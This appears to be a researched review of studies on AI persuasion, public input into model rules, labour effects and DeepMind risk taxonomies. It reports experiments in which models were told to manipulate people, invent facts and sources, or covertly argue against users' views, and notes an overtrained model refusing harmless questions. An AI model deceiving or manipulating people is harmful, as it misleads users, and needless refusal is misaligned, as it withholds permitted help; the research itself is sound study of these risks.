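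The early-warning argument is reasonable for programmers, who use Claude heavily. It is weaker for occupations that rarely appear in Claude's data, because those workers may not use AI or may use another company's. Researchers can find out which by surveying workers. Bick and colleagues found that in 80% of occupations, at least one in five workers used AI, though in most of those occupations fewer than half did. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 70.9% of special education teachers and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, roughly double what common exposure scores predicted. This evidence comes from outside the labs, although Deming worked on both this survey and OpenAI's study.

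None of these figures measures what happens to employment. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), economists at the universities of Chicago and Copenhagen, note that forecasts range from dramatic job losses within a few years to modest effects over a decade. They say this is partly because there is little evidence on how labour markets absorb a technology in its early stages.

For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are all Anthropic customers, but the finding matters for anyone reading employment statistics, because a job that a company never advertises won't appear in a count of layoffs. OpenAI worked with the freelance marketplace Upwork, whose records show what clients ask for and pay, as well as what people type into a chatbot. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported that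 demand was shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

Anthropic's economists have also studied their own employer. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of its technical hiring as employees began to use AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. By August 2026, these agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so people built tools to monitor the agents instead. While studying productivity, the economists had come across the supervision problem that Irving and Askell described in 2019. They measured how much there was to read, but not how many mistakes a reader would catch.

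## Experiments on how persuasive models are

Labs and universities have also run large experiments in which a model tries to change people's minds. These look much like the experiments Irving and Askell proposed, since a person hears an argument and makes a judgement. But most measure only how far people's views move, not whether they move closer to the truth.

In the usual design, a person rates how much they agree with a statement, often a policy proposal, from 0 to 100. They then read an argument for it or discuss it with a chatbot, and rate it again. A control group gives the same ratings but has a conversation about something unrelated. Suppose the average rating rises from 45 to 58 among people who discussed the proposal, and from 45 to 47 in the control group. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two final ratings, 11 points. Without the control group, the experimenter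 would also attribute to the chatbot the 2 points that people moved for other reasons.

### The labs' own tests

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early persuasion experiment by Durmus, Ganguli and four colleagues. They chose 28 topics on which few people have settled opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side of every topic. For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer, and Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one of the arguments. The study had 3,832 participants.

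Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was about as persuasive as the human writers, and each generation of models was more persuasive than the last. The researchers gave the models four prompts, and the one that let the model invent facts and sources was the most persuasive overall. They also tried using models instead of people to rate the arguments, but the models' ratings didn't match people's well.

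As a control, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their views hardly changed. This was the only part of the experiment where the correct answers were known, but the false answers weren't plausible, so it didn't meet Irving and Askell's criteria.

OpenAI tested persuasion for its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In one test, models replied to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Human raters scored how persuasive the models' replies and forum users' replies seemed, and usually scored the models' higher. The raters didn't report whether any reply had changed their own minds.

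OpenAI at first tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe dangers it tests for before releasing a model. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with it through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them, including a ban on political campaigning.

Google DeepMind has concentrated on manipulation, which it defines as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The definition comes from a 2024 paper that Sophie Bridgers, the cognitive scientist on DeepMind's safety team, wrote with many others. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Depending on the study, participants gave their view of a policy,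 divided pretend money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.

About a third of the participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was given no instructions to manipulate and was told not to deceive. The rest read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

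A second model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without them. But the two models were about equally effective on policy questions, and both changed more minds than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, though the model may have used them when people were already resisting. Counting a model's manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict its influence.

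The effects were largest in finance and smallest in health, and people in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries. The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to reading, and the total effect of the arguments could be larger. The researchers invented the funds and supplements and gave each pair a trade-off, though they could have made one option clearly better. One sleep supplement worked quickly but could leave people groggy, while the other was slower and gentler. Neither choice was wrong, so the study couldn't measure whether the model led people to choose badly.

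### The largest trials

The largest trials have come from universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving's former employer. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes three experiments with more than 76,000 participants, about 20 times as many as in Anthropic's study. The results appeared in the journal Science in 2025. People discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or presenting information.

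Tailoring arguments to each person added less than one point, although many people had expected AI to persuade this way. Further training on examples of successful persuasion helped far more, increasing the effect by as much as 51%, according to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the Science paper. Prompting a model to emphasise facts and evidence made the effect 27% larger than simply telling it to be persuasive. With the right training, a small open model could match much larger ones.

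The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. AISI cautions that this doesn't mean false claims are more convincing than true ones. A model that has to make many factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

The next large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders by analysing 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions. The humans included ordinary crowdworkers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for doing well.

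Crowdworkers moved people's views by 4.7 points compared with the control group, canvassers by 6.9, tournament winners by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved them by about 13. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These debaters then moved views by 9.7 points, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

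Irving and Askell had worried about finding debaters good enough for a fair test, and this study shows that it can be done with enough money. More than 1,100 people competed in its tournament, which resembles the search for superforecasters that Irving and Askell admired. The tournament was held to find the best persuaders, though, while they had wanted to find the best judges.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker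 predictor.

People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This may be the study's most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use human judges to supervise AI.

But making more claims may not always make an AI more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. Telling it to be brief halved the length of its messages and cut the number of claims by about a third, with no detectable loss of effect. The AI did about as well when it was not told to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, lowering belief by 11.6 points. Warning people that it would try to persuade them also made no detectable difference.

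### Whether the effects last outside the experiment

In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

AI can also influence what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. But a model that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports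 earlier experiments on petitions and donations, which found sizeable effects on behaviour that didn't correspond to the effects on attitudes.

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

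These were open attempts to persuade people who had agreed to a long conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some people's chatbots covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of that group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

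Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 21-point figure isn't directly comparable with the 13 points in the debaters' study, because someone who moves from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale has switched sides on a yes-or-no question. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, since a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

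Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point in the LessWrong post *Where is all the AI persuasion?* He argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of them. The covert experiment helps explain why. But it tested one policy that came up only when users raised a related topic, so it doesn't rule out larger effects on people who ask a chatbot for political advice every week.

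### Persuasion without a right answer

Even a champion debater in one of these experiments has no opponent, so the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate in Irving and Askell's sense. Most of the trials are also about policy questions, which have no agreed right answer, so the researchers can't mark anyone's final view as correct or incorrect.

A simple example shows what this leaves out. Suppose half the readers, chosen at random, see an argument for the true answer to a question, and the other half see an argument for a false one. In the first group, belief in the true answer rises by 25 points. In the second, belief in the false answer rises by 15 points, so belief in the truth falls by 15. The average persuasion effect is

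(25 + 15) / 2 = 20 points

and the average gain in belief in the truth is

(25 − 15) / 2 = 5 points.

An experimenter who doesn't know the correct answer can calculate only the first number. That number would still be 20 if the false argument had been stronger, but readers would then have ended up 5 points further from the truth on average.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz in which every question had two possible answers. For each question, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answers and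 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false, so arguing against one nearly always meant arguing for the truth. In a later experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

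The last two columns of this table come from the same calculation. The quiz results are in percentage points of correct answers, and the conspiracy results are in points on a 100-point belief scale.

| Persuader | Shift when arguing for the truth | Shift when arguing for a falsehood | Average persuasion effect | Average gain in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, quiz | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 12.2 | 15.1 | 13.7 | −1.5 |
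| GPT-4o, conspiracy theories | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful, conspiracy theories | 11.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

Claude was nearly twice as persuasive as the humans, but it didn't leave quiz takers better informed overall. Their scores fell by 1.5 points, a drop small enough to be chance. The drop also partly reflects people's starting scores, since someone who already gets 70% of the answers right can gain at most 30 points but lose up to 70.

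Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful made it about a third less persuasive, but people ended up with more accurate beliefs. On a test that measured only persuasion, this would look like a decline in the model's ability. Part of the change came from conversations in which the model was told to promote a conspiracy theory but failed to, and often argued against it. In the other conversations, it could still raise belief in the theory by choosing true facts that gave a false impression, which is harder for a listener to catch than an invented statistic.

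Costello and colleagues also tested newer models, this time allowing them to make up evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro increased belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. When models misled people, the researchers corrected the false claims afterwards, and people then believed the theory less than they had at the start.

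Unlike the judges in debates that other researchers have scored for accuracy, the quiz takers had no opponent to point out Claude's mistakes. Some of them still learned to be wary. If they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. Liu and colleagues found no such drop with human persuaders.

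## Asking the public what rules models should follow

Irving and Askell's 2019 paper considered one person's values at a time. A chatbot with millions of users needs default rules for people who disagree, for instance about how it should discuss politics or whether it should write erotica. If a lab trains a model only on ratings, its raters and the researchers who instruct them decide these questions. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried asking samples of the public instead.

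Few of these questions have a correct answer. Researchers can measure how much people agree, but the result depends heavily on whom they ask and how they add up the votes.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

Constitutional AI relies on written principles that outsiders can read and argue about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents this as an advantage over the opaque choices of crowdworkers. But Anthropic's employees had chosen Claude's principles themselves. In 2023 the company and Saffron Huang's nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to propose some. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

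The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. Participants also needed to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since people in pilots without this filter often wrote off-topic statements. The researchers thought the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, as 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But people can hear of ChatGPT with much less interest in AI than it takes to have talked about it in the past month, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in the subject.

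Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for large online consultations, to vote on short statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. After casting at least 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Participants couldn't reply to one another, so the process was more like a survey that respondents help write than a discussion.

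The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate or irrelevant, which left 275. It also removed requests that changing the constitution couldn't meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's blog post about the project, gives another example of a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. Anthropic acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

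### How Polis measures consensus

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they voted. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe a 2015 consultation on whether Uber should be legal in Taiwan. Participants split into supporters and opponents, but both groups strongly favoured requiring drivers to carry liability insurance. A list of the most popular statements could leave out such common ground if one group were much larger than the other.

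To find it, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The added numbers matter only when there are few votes. With no votes, the estimate is one half. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's group-aware consensus score, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are two groups, one of 900 people and one of 100, and everyone votes on two statements:

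| Statement | Agree in the group of 900 | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 810 | 10 | 82% | 811/902 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| Y | 630 | 70 | 70% | 631/902 × 71/102 ≈ 0.49 |

X would win a majority vote, but Y scores about five times as high because most people in both groups accept it.

The votes on Anthropic's chatbot also produced two groups of voters. The researchers ranked the statements by score, split them into distinct ideas and kept the top 95, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 ideas. This put the cutoff score at 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each to reach that score.

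Such a high bar protects minorities, but it also excludes the questions on which people disagree most. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. The model will still get requests in which liberty and welfare conflict, and without a public rule, its behaviour will depend on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

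The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups but only 0.33 if there are five, so the same cutoff can be much stricter in one consultation than in another.

Most statements were fairly popular, with a median score of 0.70, and Huang and colleagues took this as a sign of common ground among Americans. That may be too optimistic, because it is hard to object to a statement such as "AI should be respectful", and people who agree on it may still disagree about how to answer a particular question respectfully. The researchers also recognised this problem.

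### From statements to a trained model

The researchers next merged similar statements. For example, three that opposed racism, sexism or discrimination in slightly different words became one principle. Merging kept the constitution short, but it also discarded evidence of how many people had the same idea. Anthropic said it wasn't sure merging was the right choice. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

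About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

The team trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. For each training prompt, a grader model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and the team trained the new model on those choices. The first versions were irritating because the training had rewarded harmlessness far more than helpfulness. One replied to "hey" by apologising for earlier harmful responses it had never given. The team had to reduce the weight on harmlessness before the models were usable.

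In the final comparison, the two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability. Paid raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness. They slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by a barely statistically significant 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

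When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists believe it was real, and the standard model refused to answer. On political survey questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of real Americans than the standard model's were, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial AI, so a model that follows their rules doesn't have to share their opinions.

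None of these tests directly measured how well the model followed its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it called likely a mistake, because some of the public's principles may rarely have been relevant to them. The lower bias scores are therefore good evidence that a different constitution changed the model, but weaker evidence that participants got what they had asked for.

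The experiment also made no progress on the 2019 problem. Under one public principle, the grader should choose the answer that least endorses misinformation. People can vote for that rule even if they can't tell which of two answers contains the misinformation, and in this method a model makes that judgement.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

OpenAI's first efforts also date from 2023. Its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a June pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project, in which members of the US public helped rank the risks of AI. Through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, OpenAI also gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on how models should behave. In January 2024 it said it would form a team of researchers and engineers, called Collective Alignment, to build on their work.

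That May, OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the US. One of the study's four core contributors was Tyna Eloundou, first author on the exposure-score paper *GPTs are GPTs*.

These people each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec and, unlike Anthropic's participants, they didn't propose general rules. Judging actual answers avoids some of the vagueness of a statement such as "AI should be respectful", but someone then has to work out a general rule from the rankings.

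OpenAI first had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ranker had already been trained on human preference data and may have agreed with people partly for that reason. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably influenced how the ranker interpreted the Spec. Ranking the answers again without the Spec would help show how much the document contributed.

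OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and checked whether they brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the model had missed. But a researcher can't read all the answers from a very large group. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the proposed rules were what they had meant.

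### Asking people for their reasons

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in January, examined why people preferred one answer to another. It presented data from the same study, in which participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do) and could also write their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

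Some of these criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant's criterion was to include Islamic context, while another criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The researchers kept the full set and also made a shorter one with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. As with Polis, the shorter set is tidier because it leaves out disagreement, and the researchers warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

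In the full set, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at an average of 5 has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. When a participant wrote a criterion, only that participant rated it, so a single rating of 10 gives it as much weight as 16 ratings averaging 5. Hitzig and colleagues said their formula wasn't necessarily the best and invited others to try alternatives.

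They tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family generally met about two of the four criteria in the shorter set. The researchers presented the score as a diagnosis rather than a training target, since a perfect score would also mean copying the biases of a fairly small group.

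### DeepMind's experiments on agreement and fairness

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's participants discussed their views among themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, Science, 2024) describes a system Google DeepMind tested to help groups do so. The system is known as the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate.

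Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as a disputed British policy. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the winning statement. The members criticise it, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, who preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Group members' views also tended to converge, and the researchers got similar results with a sample chosen to represent the UK population. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the comparison doesn't show that the system is better than a skilled mediator. AI-written text can also be persuasive, so it's unclear whether views converged because people understood each other better or because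 the AI wrote a convincing compromise.

DeepMind's other experiment gave people a reason to set aside their own interests. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose fair rules for a society if they didn't know their own position in it, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Saffron Huang was a co-author.

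In one version, participants played a game in groups, with each member harvesting trees from a separate field. Some fields had many trees and others few. An AI assistant could spend most of its time in the dense fields, which would produce the largest total harvest, or help the players who had the least. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

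Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people who didn't know their position more often chose to help the worst-off. They also more often explained their choice in terms of fairness and were more likely to stick with it once they knew how it would affect them. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference.

The way researchers ask can change which rule people choose, which is useful to know when writing rules for a chatbot. It is less clear how to hide people's positions from them outside a game, since someone voting on whether an AI should write campaign messages usually knows which party they support.

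### What reached the released models

The public constitution had one documented effect on a commercial model. In 2024, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the company added one principle from it to Claude 3's constitution. The principle was that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and Anthropic says adding it reduced stereotype bias. Most of Claude 3's other principles were ones the company had published in May 2023. About half of the public's ideas had no close match in Anthropic's constitution, so the company could have added dozens more.

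Anthropic has since replaced that constitution. Earlier versions were lists of separate rules, while the 2026 version explains the reasons behind them, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the new version. Experts can find problems that a public survey would miss, but nobody chose them to represent the people who use Claude.

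OpenAI adopted some changes from its survey and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the main ones. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a general audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular groups or people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work. The survey didn't test whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and a change to it affects users only once they do.

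DeepMind's two experiments were research on methods, and neither is known to have changed the rules of a released model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, concludes that AI companies have clearly explored democratic approaches to alignment but don't seem to have adopted them in any meaningful way. That seems fair, with the small exceptions of Claude 3's disability principle and OpenAI's changes to its Spec.

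### Who chooses the question and keeps the decision

In all of the labs' own exercises, the company or its partner chose the participants and the question, and the company decided what to do with the answers. Critics call it "participation washing" when an organisation uses consultation mainly to look democratic. *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, cites this concern and finds very little earlier research on how such labs involve the public.

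*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) makes the objection more precise by separating alignment from collective control. A model can behave as people want even if they have no power over it. To have control, people also need a say in who takes part, which decisions are open to them and how their input affects the outcome. By this standard, Anthropic's experiment gave participants real influence over a research model and very little over Claude.

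The labs have a reasonable defence of their veto. OpenAI's participants ranked answers to individual prompts, and the researchers didn't ask them to consider what would happen if millions of people received tailored political messages. A company that adopted every popular rule could do harm that no participant had intended. OpenAI's researchers also published their data, and Anthropic listed its judgement calls in unusual detail, so outsiders can see where the labs departed from the public's wishes. Without these exercises, employees would still have made these decisions, but with less information.

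These replies justify having a veto, but they don't explain why the company should hold it. A lab could let an independent panel decide which public proposals are too dangerous, or commit in advance to adopting any that pass a threshold unless it publishes a reason not to. OpenAI's study came closest to the second option because it reported some of the rejected proposals, but OpenAI had made no such commitment beforehand.

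Another proposal is to keep asking the public for input. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a process for repeatedly revising a model's constitution, drawing on political theory, participatory design and citizen science. This has an advantage over a single survey, because a rule that people approved in 2023 may suit later models badly. But the process needs someone with the authority to make amendments. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is too early to make Claude's constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change and public debate has barely begun.

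Governments could impose rules on models, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, is an obstacle to regulating the contents of AI constitutions in the US.

Some critics think the rules for chatbots are the wrong thing to vote on. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their method didn't cover a company's other decisions and might distract people from them. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a handful of executives and officials make the important decisions in private. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Anthropic asked its participants to help pick rules for a chatbot, so they had no way to call for such a pause.

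*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes asking a citizens' assembly how fast frontier AI should be developed. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the labs and national governments. Because of this independence, no company would control the question, but the assembly could slow development only if labs or governments agreed to follow its decisions.

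## Risk taxonomies and evaluation frameworks at Google DeepMind

Ethics researchers at Google DeepMind have written taxonomies, which are structured lists of the harms an AI system might cause, and evaluation frameworks, which set out what to test and who should test it. For this work they have mostly reviewed other people's research and run fewer experiments of their own.

### Twenty-one risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking to a chatbot that seems human, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. The team finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

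The 23 authors collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender, linguistics, and technology in society, as well as from news reports and the work of civil society organisations. They added some risks from their own experience, then grouped them all by how they arise. For instance, models produce stereotypes because they accurately reproduce what people have written, including their prejudices. Knowing how a risk arises can suggest a remedy. If a model leaks private data that was in its training data, developers can start by removing the private data from the training data. But a remedy for one risk can worsen another, as when a filter for toxic language makes a model work less well for some social groups.

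The researchers illustrated each risk with an invented exchange and labelled the risk "observed", or "anticipated" if no one had yet found evidence of the harm in the real world. In one exchange, a user asks what a family is, and the model describes a man and a woman who get married and have children, leaving out single parents and childless couples. The researchers counted this as observed. They also counted stereotyping as observed, since GPT-3 had linked "Muslim" to "terrorist" in 23% of cases in one test.

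The labels separate evidence from speculation, but they depend on what people have examined. Anyone can find a stereotype by reading a model's output, but finding out whether users believe a false answer requires studying the users.

Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, including superintelligence. Those risks had led Irving to work on debate, but the two lines of research still overlapped. Irving co-wrote the taxonomy, and his Scalable Alignment Team listed it among its own collaborative work in 2022, when the team was advertising for a cognitive scientist. The team also welcomed applicants who cared about the harms in the taxonomy, provided they wanted to remove those harms even in subtle cases that people struggle to detect.

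### Three layers of tests

A taxonomy of risks doesn't include methods for measuring them. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) proposed testing each risk at three layers: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on wider systems such as the economy. The idea came from safety engineering, where engineers used to check a system part by part. This works badly when people and software interact in many ways, because some dangers come from the interaction.

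The researchers used misinformation as their main example. The table gives a simplified version.

| Layer | Question | Possible test | Who is best placed to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model give false answers? | Check its answers against known facts | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Do people believe them? | Show people the answers and measure what they believe afterwards | The company that builds a product on the model |
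| Systemic impact | Do they affect public knowledge or trust? | Track trust in the media, or the spread of false AI-made content | Governments and other outside organisations |

Google DeepMind (2023) published a chart that divides responsibility in the same way. Google makes both the Gemini models and the Gemini app, so it is responsible for the first two rows of the table.

A capability test can show that an output is false but not whether it will mislead anyone. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but harmless, whereas an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon fooled several news outlets in May 2023 and briefly moved the US stock market.

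At the human interaction layer, psychologists can run controlled experiments on what makes people believe a falsehood, such as hearing it repeatedly or trusting its source. They also need to check whether people still believe what is true. Labelling some content as fake, for example, can make unlabelled content seem more accurate than it is.

Researchers can measure systemic effects only after many people are using a system. One study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, in places with different levels of access to an AI system. Such studies can detect effects that no laboratory experiment would, but it is hard to be sure what caused a change, and the results come too late to influence the release.

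Suppose chatbot A gets 10 out of 100 medical questions wrong and its users notice six of the mistakes. Chatbot B gets only five wrong, but it writes so convincingly that its users notice none. B does better on a capability test, so a company that tested only this first layer would choose it, even though B leaves its users with five false beliefs and A leaves its users with four.

### What the existing tests covered

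DeepMind's researchers also surveyed existing tests. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200, published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. The large majority covered only text, four covered audio and none covered video. Several risks had few tests or none. Most tests examined the model in isolation, and *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 6%, or about a dozen, took account of how people interact with AI.

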